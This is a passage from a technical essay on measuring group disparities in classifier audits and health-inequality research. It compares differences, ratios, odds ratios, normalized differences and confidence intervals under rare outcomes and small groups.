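Their second example shows the opposite pattern. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, obesity among American men rose from 13.8% to 24.1% for the less educated and from 8.6% to 17.1% for the more educated. The difference grew from 5.2 to 7 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41. An analyst who used only the ratio would report progress towards equality, even though obesity rose by more percentage points in the group that already had more of it.

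In both examples, the difference conflicts with only one of the two possible ratios, and counting the opposite outcome removes the conflict. The ratio of the two groups' shares of men who were not obese moved away from 1, from 0.94 to 0.92, so the gap widened by this ratio as well as by the difference. The ratio of the shares of men who did not die of prostate cancer moved slightly closer to 1, so that gap narrowed by both measures.

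There is nevertheless a good argument for the ratio when health is improving. If both groups' death rates fall and the ratio of the higher to the lower falls too, the difference must also have fallen. The difference can fall without the ratio falling, so a falling ratio is a stricter test of progress. Harper and colleagues accept the mathematics but ask why the relative speed of improvement should be the standard. In their view, an analyst who reports only the ratio endorses a strict form of egalitarianism, in which equality matters regardless of how healthy anyone is. An analyst who also looks at the difference can consider other concerns, such as how many people die.

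Asada (2010), in *On the choice of absolute or relative inequality measures*, disputes that interpretation, arguing that someone who cares only about inequality could use either measure to describe a single population. In almost any real comparison of several populations, the level of health in each group influences both measures, so the choice between them does not depend on whether equality matters for its own sake. Asada's argument is stronger, because the difference contains no more information about overall health than the ratio does. Death rates of 2% and 1%, for example, have the same difference as rates of 51% and 50%. An analyst who cares about the overall level has to report it separately.

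Others have defended the difference on practical grounds. According to *How do trends in mortality inequalities by deprivation and education*, a study of Scotland, England and Wales, Mackenbach and colleagues argued that a smaller absolute gap should count as success because relative gaps are harder to reduce while health is improving. As a counterexample, the study cites falls in relative mortality inequalities in both Great Britain and the United States. Even if relative gaps were harder to reduce, that would be a weak reason to choose the difference, because how easily governments can reach a target does not determine which inequality matters.

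Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, tested whether the difference or the ratio between groups is independent of the outcome's overall level. They used survey data on child deaths, immunisation, antenatal care and skilled help at birth from 43 low- and middle-income countries, and compared the poorest 40% of each population with the richest 40%. Both measures varied with the overall level. Ratios tended to be higher where the outcome was rarer, while differences tended to be largest at middle levels and small at both extremes.

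Part of the pattern is unavoidable. If half the population is poor and 90% of all children are immunised, the rate among the poor must be at least 80%, because the rate among the rich cannot exceed 100%. The ratio is therefore at most 1.25 and the difference at most 20 points. But these ceilings did not explain the whole pattern, and countries with similar overall levels could have very different gaps. Skilled staff attended about 55% of births in both Malawi and Peru, yet the gap between rich and poor was 23 points in Malawi and 60 in Peru. Houweling and colleagues conclude that nobody can justify preferring either measure by claiming that it is independent of the overall level. This weakens the argument that ratios carry over between settings, but differences have no advantage in this respect either.

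The same data show how much labelling matters. In Brazil, poor women were more than 20 times as likely as rich women to give birth without skilled help, but rich women were only 1.38 times as likely to have it. Houweling and colleagues ranked the countries by each version of the ratio and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). The agreement was 0.40 for immunisation, 0.32 for child deaths, −0.02 for antenatal care and −0.47 for help at birth, where countries that looked more equal by one ratio tended to look less equal by the other.

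### How presentation changes the verdict

The choice of measure also influences what readers conclude. Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, showed 40 university students graphs of death rates from fictional diseases in two populations before and after a health programme. Each student first judged the change in inequality from the death rates alone, then saw the same rates with an added graph of either the difference or the ratio.

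When the difference fell and the ratio rose, about 60% of the first judgements were that inequality had decreased, and about a third were that it had increased. After the students saw the second graph, 70% of judgements in the ratio group were that inequality had increased, compared with 25% in the difference group. Both groups could see the death rates throughout. When the two measures moved in the same direction, the choice of graph did not affect the judgements. The sample was a small group of students, but doctors show a similar effect. The protocol on treatment effects reports that clinicians are more willing to prescribe a drug described as halving the risk of death than one described as cutting it from 2% to 1%, though both descriptions can apply to the same drug.

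Publishing the two rates lets readers compute any measure, but the students' first judgements suggest that this is not enough to make readers agree. With the rates alone, most students judged by the difference without prompting, while a large minority did not.

Guidance on health research generally asks for both measures. Harper, King and Young cite STROBE, a widely used set of reporting standards for observational studies, as an example. *Extending the PRISMA statement to equity-focused systematic reviews (PRISMA-E 2012)* gives "presenting both relative and absolute differences between groups" as an example of good practice, and reports that there are more than 20 ways to measure health inequality. The World Health Organization holds that results meant to influence policy need both measures, according to *Magnitude and trends in inequalities in healthcare‐seeking behavior for pneumonia*,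 a study of young children in Bangladesh. Houweling and colleagues suggest also reporting the overall level of the outcome, and describing the gap for both the outcome and its opposite.

An auditor of classifiers can report both measures with almost no extra work, since both come from the same two rates. Reporting both also makes it harder to pick whichever measure supports a preferred conclusion, a risk that *When the technical is also normative* raises about indices of health inequality. But an audit often has to end in a pass or a fail. If the difference is within its tolerance and the ratio is not, reporting both shows the conflict but doesn't resolve it.

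### The odds ratio

The odds ratio is the best known of several measures that fall between the difference and the ratio. It divides one group's odds of selection by the other's, where the odds are the selection rate divided by the rejection rate. In the hiring example, group A's odds are 0.56/0.44 = 1.27 and group B's are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, so dividing B's odds by A's gives an odds ratio of 0.52. The odds ratio also equals the ratio of selection rates divided by the ratio of rejection rates, here 0.71/1.36.

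The odds ratio uses both outcomes, so it describes a gap of the same size whichever outcome is counted. Counting rejections changes it from 0.52 to its reciprocal, 1.91. It also varies less than the ordinary ratio when a cut-off moves. In the extended version of Scanlan's example, the odds ratio stays between 0.31 and 0.45 while the ratio of pass rates goes from 0.32 to 0.92. If the scores followed logistic distributions with equal spreads, which look much like normal ones, the odds ratio would be the same at every cut-off.

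People misread the odds ratio. When an outcome is rare, it is close to the ordinary ratio, so readers often treat the two as the same. When the outcome is common, the odds ratio is much further from 1 than the ordinary ratio. In an example from *Monitoring trends in socioeconomic health inequalities*, 75% of a lower social class and 60% of a higher one smoke. The lower class is 1.25 times as likely to smoke, but the odds ratio is 2. If the rates then fall to 60% and 43%, the ordinary ratio rises to 1.40 while the odds ratio hardly changes. An auditor who applied the 0.8 threshold to odds ratios would flag a classifier that selects 90% of one group and 87% of the other. The odds ratio also doesn't show how many people are affected, and it is zero or undefined when a classifier selects everyone or no one in a group.

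### A ratio with a floor

Than concedes that the ordinary ratio can mislead when both risks are close to zero. Suppose a classifier trained on n examples has an error rate of 1/n in one group and 1/n² in the other. As n grows, both rates and their difference shrink towards zero, but the ratio grows without limit. With 1,000 examples, the rates are one in a thousand and one in a million, so the ratio is 1,000 even though errors are rare in both groups.

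Than's solution is a floor, c, under the denominator:

floored ratio = one group's risk / the larger of c and the other group's risk

When the second group's risk is above the floor, the floored ratio is the ordinary ratio. Below the floor, the formula divides the first group's risk by a constant, so it limits how large that risk can be and no longer compares the groups. A value of 1 then no longer means that the groups have equal risks. With a floor of 0.05, two groups that both have a risk of 0.01 get a floored ratio of 0.2.

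An auditor can avoid this by applying the floor to the relative gap instead, dividing the difference between the rates by the larger rate or by c, whichever is greater. Equal rates then always give zero, and when both rates are below c, the result is the difference divided by c. The table compares the measures on four pairs of rates, with a floor of 0.05 and the larger rate as the numerator of each ratio.

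| Rates | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | Than's floored ratio | Floored relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.002 and 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2.02 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

The floored gap separates Than's two original cases, 0.02 against 0.20, without treating a gap of one in a thousand as equally serious.

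The smallest difference that an audit can flag is the floor multiplied by the tolerance. With a floor of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.2, that is 0.01, or one person in 100. A floor of 0.5 with the same tolerance reproduces two familiar rules, a maximum difference of 0.1 when the larger rate is below one half and the four-fifths rule when it is above. Than recommends no particular value for c, and one cannot be derived mathematically, because it depends on how large a gap the auditor is willing to ignore.

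The concession also exposes an inconsistency in Than's case. The main argument against the difference is that it understates disparities when risks are low, but in defending the floor, Than writes that it may exaggerate negligible gaps in the same situation. The first criticism is the sound one, because the difference between two rates below 0.1 is always within a tolerance of 0.1.

Than further argues that strict limits on the ratio can force a developer to collect exponentially more training data, which would be a serious burden, but the proof does not establish this. It uses a case in which the training data cover at most half of the situations that arise in one group. Any algorithm has to guess in the rest, so the group's expected error rate is at least one quarter. This holds for any floor on the ratio, and even with no fairness requirement.

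### What depends on the auditor's aims

Many of these disputes can be settled mathematically. The difference between two groups' selection rates is the same size as the difference between their rejection rates, but this isn't true of the ratio. No measure of a gap's size can stay the same both when the two rates are multiplied by a common factor and when selections and rejections are swapped. A limit on either the difference or the ratio is linear in the groups' selection rates, so ease of training is a poor reason to choose between them. The difference converts directly into a number of people, but converting the ratio also requires a selection rate.

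An auditor cannot tell from any of this which disparity is worse. Suppose an organisation uses two classifiers and can fix only one. Each assesses 10,000 qualified people from group B. The first wrongly rejects 2% of them and 1% of qualified people in group A. The second wrongly rejects 30% in group B and 27% in group A.

| | Group A | Group B | Extra rejections in group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
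| First classifier | 1% | 2% | 100 | 2.00 |
| Second classifier | 27% | 30% | 300 | 1.11 |

If the organisation wants to reduce the number of people who lose an opportunity because of group B's higher error rate, and the opportunities are equally valuable, it should fix the second classifier. If it wants to ensure that belonging to group B doesn't multiply anyone's risk, it should fix the first. Someone might choose the second aim because a doubled risk seems a more serious breach of equal treatment, or because it suggests that something in the model works against group B in particular. The last reason is weaker than it seems, because a lenient cut-off can double the ratio of rejection rates without any change in the scores.

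The second aim also requires the auditor to say which risk should not multiply from one group to another, in this case the risk of wrongful rejection. If the auditor instead compares the groups' chances of correct selection, the ratios are 0.99 for the first classifier and 0.96 for the second, so the second classifier becomes the one to fix.

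## What rare positives and rare selections do to the measures

The usual tolerances, 0.1 for a difference and 0.8 for a ratio, do not depend on how many people a classifier selects or how many it should select. Both counts can be very small. A bank's fraud filter looks for a few criminals among thousands of honest applicants, and a university may have 30 scholarships for 1,500 students.

Researchers call many such datasets "imbalanced", but the word can mean three different things. Class imbalance means that true positives are much rarer than true negatives, or the reverse. A low selection rate means that few people get the favourable outcome, however many deserve it. The groups can also differ in size. Class imbalance and a low selection rate can each occur without the other. A scholarship programme may select few students even though most are qualified, and a cautious medical screening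 programme may call back many healthy people to find the few who are ill.

| Condition | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|
| Few true positives | Barely reflects how the true positives fare | Rests on few people, so it can take few values |
| Few selections | Always close to zero | Also close to zero, unless true positives are rare too |
| Unequal group sizes | Can go further from zero in one direction than in the other | Often rests on very few people in the smaller group |

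### The largest possible difference

Suppose the employer in the hiring example has only 30 interviews, so it selects 2% of its 1,500 applicants. If all 30 go to group A, which has 1,000 applicants, group A's selection rate is 3% and group B's is zero. The statistical parity difference is −0.03, and no other way of distributing the interviews makes it more negative. A classifier that selects no one from group B therefore stays within a tolerance of 0.1, although its impact ratio is 0.

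The equal opportunity difference is no better here. Group A has 600 qualified applicants, so 30 interviews give it a true positive rate of at most 0.05, and group B's rate can be at most 0.05 lower. The difference can be much larger if qualified people are as rare as interviews. With 20 qualified applicants in group A and 10 in group B, the classifier could select all 20 and none of the 10. The equal opportunity difference would then be −1, while the statistical parity difference would still be at most 0.03 in size.

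Let s be the overall selection rate and a be group A's share of the applicants. For any s and a, the statistical parity difference in group A's favor is largest when the classifier selects everyone in group A before anyone in group B. If s is less than a, the classifier selects only members of group A. Group A's selection rate is then s/a and group B's is zero, so the gap is s/a. If s is more than a, the classifier selects all of group A and rejects only members of group B. The gap then equals group B's rejection rate, (1 − s)/(1 − a). The limit is always the smaller of these two expressions, which is the formula given earlier for the largest gap.

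The formula comes from Žliobaitė (2015), *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*. She compares the worst case to a "supposedly fictional" evacuation of the Titanic in which all first-class passengers have priority over third-class passengers.

To find the largest gap against group A, the auditor uses group B's share instead of group A's. The table gives both limits when group A is two thirds of the applicants.

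| Overall selection rate | Largest gap against group B | Largest gap against group A |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 50.7% (hiring example) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 98% | 0.06 | 0.03 |

At a selection rate of 5%, a classifier that selects only from group B has a gap of 0.15 and fails the 0.1 tolerance, while one that selects only from group A has a gap of 0.075 and passes. The same tolerance can therefore detect the exclusion of the larger group but miss the exclusion of the smaller one. In this applicant pool, even a classifier that selects no one from group B passes the test unless the employer selects more than 100 of the 1,500 people.

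### The normalized difference

Žliobaitė's remedy is to divide the gap by this limit, which gives the normalized difference. It is −0.21 in the hiring example, and it reaches −1 when group B is as far behind as the number of selections allows. If the employer with 30 interviews gives 25 to group A and 5 to group B, the selection rates are 2.5% and 1%. The plain difference is only −0.015, but the normalized difference is −0.5.

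The published formula needs a small correction because it divides by the limit on the gap against group B even when group B is ahead. If all 30 interviews go to group B, its selection rate is 6%, and the formula gives 0.06/0.03 = 2, although the measure is supposed to stay between −1 and 1. Dividing by the limit for the group that is behind gives 0.06/0.06 = 1.

Žliobaitė tested the measure on Adult, a dataset of US census records often used to predict whether someone has a high income, with high income as the favourable outcome. She trained a logistic regression without sex as an input and then varied its cut-off. The gap between men and women shrank to zero as the share of people selected approached none or all, although no one's score had changed. The normalized difference stayed roughly flat over a large part of the range.

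She also compared several classifiers at their default cut-offs. For the "relabelled" rows, she first used Kamiran and Calders' method of changing some training labels to remove the gap between men and women. The differences are in percentage points, and the normalized differences are percentages of the limit.

| | Selected | Men minus women | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 24.7% | 19.9 | 54.4 |
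| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 17.6 | 59.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 14.4% | 10.9 | 51.3 |
| Logistic regression, relabelled | 22.1% | 6.9 | 21.3 |
| Naive Bayes, relabelled | 15.4% | 6.8 | 29.7 |

Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, appears to remove almost half of the gap in the true labels when the gap is measured by the plain difference. Most of that reduction comes from selecting fewer people, and the normalized difference barely falls. The two relabelled models have almost the same plain difference, but naive Bayes selects fewer people, so its gap is a larger share of the largest gap possible.

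Normalizing removes the limit, but the cut-off still affects the measure in other ways. Suppose group A makes up two thirds of the candidates in the extended version of Scanlan's example, where the two groups' test scores follow bell curves half a standard deviation apart. The normalized difference is 0.59 in size when 5% of group A passes, 0.20 when 70% passes and 0.34 when 95% passes. An auditor who uses it to compare a selective employer with a lenient one therefore still has to account for the cut-off.

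The normalized difference is also more like a ratio than its name suggests. When s is less than a, its size depends only on the impact ratio, r, and group A's share of the applicants:

normalized difference = a(1 − r) / (a + (1 − a)r)

In the hiring example, a is 0.667 and r is 0.714, so the normalized difference is again 0.21. In the same applicant pool, a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a normalized difference of 0.14. When s is more than a, the normalized difference depends on the ratio of rejection rates instead. For a selective classifier, the normalized difference is therefore a rescaled impact ratio, and an auditor who uses it is comparing the groups' relative chances of selection.

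The rescaling makes the result depend on each group's share of the applicants. If the two groups in the hiring example were the same size and kept their selection rates of 0.56 and 0.40, the limit would be 0.96 and the normalized difference would be −0.17 instead of −0.21.

### Žliobaitė's simulations

In her survey of discrimination measures, Žliobaitė used artificial data to test how well six measures recover a known amount of discrimination. She tested the plain difference, the normalized difference, the impact ratio, the odds ratio, elift (a group's selection rate divided by the overall rate) and mutual information (how much a person's group reveals about the decision).

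Each simulated dataset had 10,000 people with randomly assigned scores and groups. To create 30% discrimination, for example, she picked 30% of the people at random and reassigned their groups so that the highest scores in that subset belonged to group A. The top scorers in the whole dataset then received the favourable outcome. She varied the amount of discrimination, the selection rate and the group sizes, and averaged 100 runs per setting.

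The plain difference understated discrimination when the selection rate or the group sizes were far from one half. When 90% of the people were in group B and 90% of everyone was selected, the difference was close to zero even at nearly 100% discrimination, because in that setting it cannot exceed 0.1/0.9, or 0.11.

Ratios had the opposite problem at low selection rates. Suppose 10% of people are selected, 90% are in group B and there is 10% discrimination. The expected selection rates are 19% for group A and 9% for group B, so the impact ratio is 0.47. With the same selection rate and group sizes, the four-fifths rule would flag any discrimination above about 2.4%. Žliobaitė also objects that ratios treat disadvantages to the two groups asymmetrically.

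She recommends the normalized difference in general, and the plain difference if the groups and the outcomes are both well balanced. She advises against ratios because they are hard to interpret and easily mislead. She adds that no such measure is enough by itself, and that an analyst should first divide people into segments with similar qualifications.

The simulations support the warning about the plain difference more strongly than the recommendation of the normalized difference, which performs best because the simulations define discrimination in the same way. In the simulated data, the disadvantaged share of the population has the largest possible gap and the rest has none. The expected gap is therefore the amount of discrimination multiplied by the largest possible gap, so dividing by that maximum must return the amount of discrimination set in the simulation.

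Whether a ratio "exaggerates" depends on the same definition. In the 10% example, members of group A are about twice as likely to be selected, so someone who cares about relative chances might call 0.47 accurate. The impact ratio also doesn't always make discrimination look worse. If 90% of people are in group B, 90% of all people are selected, and everyone rejected is in group B, the selection rates are 100% for group A and 89% for group B. The impact ratio is then 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule.

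### Low rates in recent audits

Tests on real tasks show both problems. Narla calls a model "near-fair" if the largest difference in how often it flags any two groups is below 0.05. All four near-fair models predict loan defaults, so selection means being flagged as a bad risk. One of them, the Lending Club model, rarely flags anyone but flags the lowest income quarter 2.78 times as often as the highest. The normalized difference between these two equally sized groups is 0.47, almost half of the largest possible gap. A model can therefore be called near-fair because it rarely flags anyone, not only because it treats the groups alike.

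A classifier that selects few people can still fail a difference test if it selects one sex at a much higher rate than the other and its overall selection rate is not too low. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, a system tested on 14,653 Adult records advanced 12.8% of them, with an impact ratio of 0.078 by sex. If men were two thirds of the records, as in the full dataset, the system advanced about 18% of men and 1.4% of women, a difference of 17 percentage points, which exceeds the usual tolerance. If it had advanced 5% of people with the same impact ratio, the difference would have been under 7 points and the system would have passed.

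In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed 1,505 photographs of faces to eight vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and asked about hiring, crime and health. They measured how often each demographic group received an adverse answer, such as being labelled a suspect. The models' average gaps between groups ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 percentage points, all below the tolerance of 10 points. But where adverse answers were rare, one group could receive them several times as often as another.

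The same benchmark also has an example of a rate near 100%. Many of its questions ask for a judgement that no photograph could support, so the right answer is "cannot tell". Llama-3.2-Vision gave some other answer 99% of the time, yet its gap between groups on this measure was the smallest of the eight, at 0.7 points. Khazaie and colleagues use this result to show that a model can treat groups equally and still treat them all badly. The gap was also bound to be small, because with only 1% of answers being "cannot tell", the difference between the benchmark's 855 men and 650 women could not have exceeded 2.3 points.

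A low overall false positive rate also limits the difference between groups' false positive rates. *Turning the Tables* (2022) introduced datasets of bank account applications in which fraud is rare. Its evaluation sets the cut-off so that the classifier wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants. If two groups have equal numbers of honest applicants and every false alarm is in one group, their false positive rates are 10% and 0%, a difference of 0.1. The evaluation instead divides the lowest group's false positive rate by the highest, which gives 0 in this case. This ratio is less useful when almost no one is flagged because, as Than concedes, it can magnify negligible gaps.

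An employer that lowers its selection rate after an audit may need a new audit. In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) applied several standard methods for reducing bias to the Adult data and then changed the cut-off. The gap in selection rates varied widely, so an adjustment that worked at the default cut-off often did not work at others. They also point out that equalizing the rates reduces accuracy only slightly when selections are rare. An employer that selects 2% of applicants can at most reject all of them and select a different 2%, which changes 4% of its decisions.

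### Every possible table for 56 people

Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, studied class imbalance instead of low selection rates. They generated every possible result of classifying 56 people from two groups. Each group has a confusion table with four cells, so there are 553,270,671 ways to distribute the 56 people among the eight cells.

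For each result, the researchers calculated six differences between the groups, including those in selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. They chose differences over ratios partly on Žliobaitė's advice. Then they examined how the distribution of each measure changed with the share of true positives and the relative size of the groups. They summarised the changes as eight properties, given here for the two main measures.

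| Property | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution for any share of true positives | No | No |
| Same distribution for any group sizes | No | Yes, apart from undefined values |
| Always has many possible values | Yes | No |
| Distribution is symmetric around zero | Yes | Yes |
| Same distribution if positives and negatives swap shares | Yes | No |
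| Same distribution if the groups swap sizes | Yes | Yes |
| Chance of exact equality stays nearly constant | Yes | No |
| When it is undefined | Only if a group is empty | If a group has no true positives |

The equal opportunity difference goes wrong when only two of the 56 people are actually positive. There are ten ways to distribute these two people among the two groups' true positive and false negative cells. In six of them, both people belong to the same group, so the other group has no true positive rate and the difference is undefined. In the other four, each group has one positive person, so its true positive rate is either 0 or 1. The difference is 0 in two of these cases, 1 in one and −1 in one. When the difference is defined, an auditor would therefore find either perfect equality or the worst possible inequality.

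The false positive rate difference behaves the same way when true negatives are rare. Brzezinski and colleagues conclude that the statistical parity difference is among the most reliable measures for imbalanced data.

This conclusion depends partly on treating all the tables as equally likely. The researchers call this a strong assumption but argue that any alternative would require more. They add that the standard for a good enough classifier varies between applications, and that classifiers can be mostly wrong for a while when the world changes. However, every table has a counterpart with all the decisions reversed, so classifiers that are usually wrong get as much weight as those that are usually right.

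Even a classifier that guessed would not produce all the tables equally often. If it tossed a coin for each of 28 qualified people, it could select exactly 14 of them in 40,116,600 ways, but could select nobody in only one way. The count gives both results the same weight, so it shows which values a measure can take but not how often an auditor should expect to see them. The findings about undefined values and the number of possible values still hold, but those about the chance of exact equality are weaker.

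The researchers acknowledge that using a total of only 56 people may exaggerate how often measures are undefined or exactly zero, though they maintain that the properties hold at any size. For an auditor, the number of true positives in each group matters more than their share. If 1% of a million people are true positives, there are 10,000 of them, and the equal opportunity difference can take many values.

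### The test on income data

Brzezinski and colleagues then trained six common types of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from the Adult data. They varied the share of people with positive labels from 1% to 99%, keeping the numbers of men and women equal. For each share, they split the sample 50 times into two thirds for training and one third for testing.

The statistical parity difference stayed fairly stable throughout, while the equal opportunity difference became erratic when actual positives were rare. If 1% of people are actual positives, a test set of 363 contains about four, or two of each sex. Each group's true positive rate can then only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so changing the decision for one of these people changes the gap by 0.5. An interval showing the sampling error would make this obvious.

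The stability of the statistical parity difference is less reassuring for random forest and logistic regression, which looked stable largely because they selected almost nobody. When 1% of people were truly positive, these classifiers found on average only 3% and 4% of them, respectively, and the published scores imply that they selected fewer than 1% of all people. With groups of equal size, the gap in selection rates then cannot exceed 0.02. This explanation does not apply to naive Bayes, which selected more than half of the people.

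A stable measure can also fail to reflect the disparity that matters. Suppose the classifier in the hiring example keeps its true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.70 and its false positive rates of 0.20, but only 1% of each group is qualified. The selection rates are then 0.206 and 0.205. The statistical parity difference is −0.001, while the equal opportunity difference is still −0.10. When almost everyone in each group is unqualified, each group's selection rate is close to its false positive rate, so the statistical parity difference is almost the same as the false positive rate difference.

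### Why the two studies do not conflict

Žliobaitė warns against the plain difference for imbalanced data, and Brzezinski and colleagues recommend it. Both can be right because they vary different things. Žliobaitė changes the share of people who receive the favourable outcome, which directly limits the gap in selection rates. Brzezinski and colleagues change the share who are truly positive. In their set of tables, the average selection rate is one half whatever that share is, because each table has a counterpart with the decisions reversed. Making positives rare therefore does not make selections rare on average, and the limit has little effect.

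Rare positives and rare selections are easy to confuse because Žliobaitė calls the selection rate the balance between "classes", the word that Brzezinski and colleagues use for the true labels. The two conditions also tend to occur together, because a classifier trained on data with few positives usually selects few people, as random forest did. When both occur, an auditor cannot rely on either plain difference, because the statistical parity difference is confined to a narrow range around zero and the equal opportunity difference may depend on a handful of people.

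### When imbalance changes the classifier

Imbalance in the training data can make a classifier's decisions less equal, as well as affecting how well a measure describes them. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves that either unequal base rates or unequal group sizes can create a gap in true positive rates, even with unlimited training data. The proof assumes a classifier that does not use group membership and selects people whose estimated probability of being positive is at least one half.

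Group size matters because such a classifier learns from both groups together. Suppose a test score is equally common in both groups, and 40% of the people with that score are qualified in group A and 65% in group B. If group A is two thirds of the training data, 48% of all people with that score are qualified, so the classifier rejects them. If the groups are the same size and nothing else changes, 52.5% are qualified, so the classifier selects them. If group B has a larger share of its qualified members at such scores than group A does, rejecting people with those scores lowers group B's true positive rate more.

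Unequal base rates have a similar effect. If group B has few qualified members, the classifier sees few positive examples with their typical characteristics and may reject people who have them. Ma and colleagues prove a minimum size for the resulting gap, which grows with the difference in base rates and with group B's share of the data. The proofs require qualified members of group B to be overrepresented just below the cut-off, and group B to have the lower true positive rate even after balancing. The results therefore don't show that imbalance always causes a disparity.

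A developer can respond by adding synthetic examples until all four combinations of group and true label are equally common in the training data. Ma and colleagues prove that this reduces the gap under suitable conditions, though full balancing does not always give the best trade-off between the gap and accuracy. They still measure the gap on the original population, and an auditor should do the same. If an auditor rebalanced the hiring example's test data so that half of each group was qualified, the selection rates would become 0.50 and 0.45. The statistical parity difference would shrink from −0.16 to −0.05, although no applicant's decision would change.

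## Sampling error and small groups

The employer in the hiring example wants to know how the classifier will treat future applicants, but the 1,500 people screened so far are only a sample of the applicant population. Another 1,500 would produce slightly different rates, even with the same classifier. This variation is sampling error. It is largest in small groups, so an auditor who compares every gap with the same tolerance can mistake chance variation for a disparity. Sampling error does not arise if the auditor only wants to describe what happened to these 1,500 people.

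### The interval around a difference

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its sampling error. For the difference between two groups' rates, it is

standard error = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

where p is a group's rate and n is the number of people in its denominator. The 95% interval is the estimated difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If an auditor drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

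In the hiring example, the standard error of the difference in selection rates is √(0.56 × 0.44/1,000 + 0.40 × 0.60/500), or 0.027. The statistical parity difference is therefore −0.16 ± 0.05. The whole interval, from −0.21 to −0.11, lies beyond the usual tolerance of 0.1.

The equal opportunity difference uses only the 600 qualified applicants in group A and the 200 in group B. Its standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20/600 + 0.70 × 0.30/200), or 0.036, which gives −0.10 ± 0.07. The interval from −0.17 to −0.03 excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the interval includes the tolerance limit of −0.1, so the auditor cannot tell whether the true gap is within the tolerance.

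With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, each interval would be √10 (about 3.2) times as wide. The equal opportunity difference would be −0.10 ± 0.22. That interval includes both zero and −0.3, so it is not evidence that the classifier treats qualified people equally.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, compared such intervals with a fixed tolerance of 0.1. They split the Adult and COMPAS data at random 20 times, trained a classifier on each split and audited many subgroups. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the gap exceeded the tolerance in about half of the splits, but the interval included zero in all of them. For one large Adult subgroup, the gap was within the tolerance but the interval excluded zero.

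Ferrara and colleagues would drop the tolerance and flag any gap whose interval excludes zero. That solves the problem for small groups, but in large groups even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. An auditor can instead compare the interval with the tolerance. The classifier fails if the whole interval is beyond the tolerance, passes if it is entirely within the tolerance, and otherwise the result is inconclusive.

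Verdicts whose interval contains the limit are fragile in other ways too. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared pass-fail verdicts, with a limit of 0.05 on the gap, when the same models were run under different numerical settings. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained 0.05, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did.

### The interval around a ratio

The sampling error of a ratio is lopsided, because a ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. Statisticians therefore usually calculate the interval for its natural logarithm and convert the result back. The standard error of the logarithm is

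standard error = √( (1 − p_B)/(n_B p_B) + (1 − p_A)/(n_A p_A) )

In the hiring example, the standard error of the log impact ratio is √(0.60/200 + 0.44/560), or 0.062. Moving 1.96 standard errors either way on the log scale multiplies or divides the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.062), or 1.13, so the interval around 0.71 runs from 0.63 to 0.81. This includes 0.8, so even with 1,500 applicants the auditor cannot be confident that the true ratio is below four-fifths. The same data were enough to show that the difference is beyond 0.1.

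| Measure | Estimate | Interval with 1,500 applicants | Interval with 150 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | −0.16 | −0.21 to −0.11 | −0.33 to 0.01 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.03 | −0.32 to 0.12 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.81 | 0.49 to 1.05 |
| Ratio of true positive rates | 0.875 | 0.79 to 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.20 |

An auditor can also calculate an interval for the ratio directly, without logarithms, as *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) does. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) recommends the direct method except in samples of about 50 or fewer, partly because it is more cautious. Both ends of the direct interval are always lower than those of the log interval. In housing cases, analysts usually divide rejection rates and the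 ratio is above 1, so lowering the bottom of the interval makes it harder to conclude that a disparity exists.

For an impact ratio below 1, the direct method is less cautious than the log method, because the upper end of the interval is what matters. With 150 applicants, the direct interval runs from 0.44 to 0.99 and excludes equality, while the log interval and the interval for the difference both include it. The log method is therefore safer for the four-fifths rule.

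The precision of a ratio depends heavily on how many people the classifier selects, since n × p in the formula is the number selected. Suppose the classifier selects 28 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 10 of the 500 in group B. The impact ratio is still 0.71, but its interval now runs from 0.35 to 1.46. The difference is −0.008 ± 0.016. An auditor can be confident that the difference is small, but the ratio remains very uncertain.

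Both formulas fail when a classifier selects nobody in a group. If that group's rate is the numerator, the ratio is zero, which has no logarithm. If it is the denominator, the ratio is undefined, as *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out. The formula for the difference gives a misleading answer. If a classifier selects none of ten people, that group adds nothing to the standard error, as if ten people were enough to prove that its true rate is zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Fairness-Adaptive Classification Trees* (2024) notes that better methods exist for small samples, for both differences and ratios.

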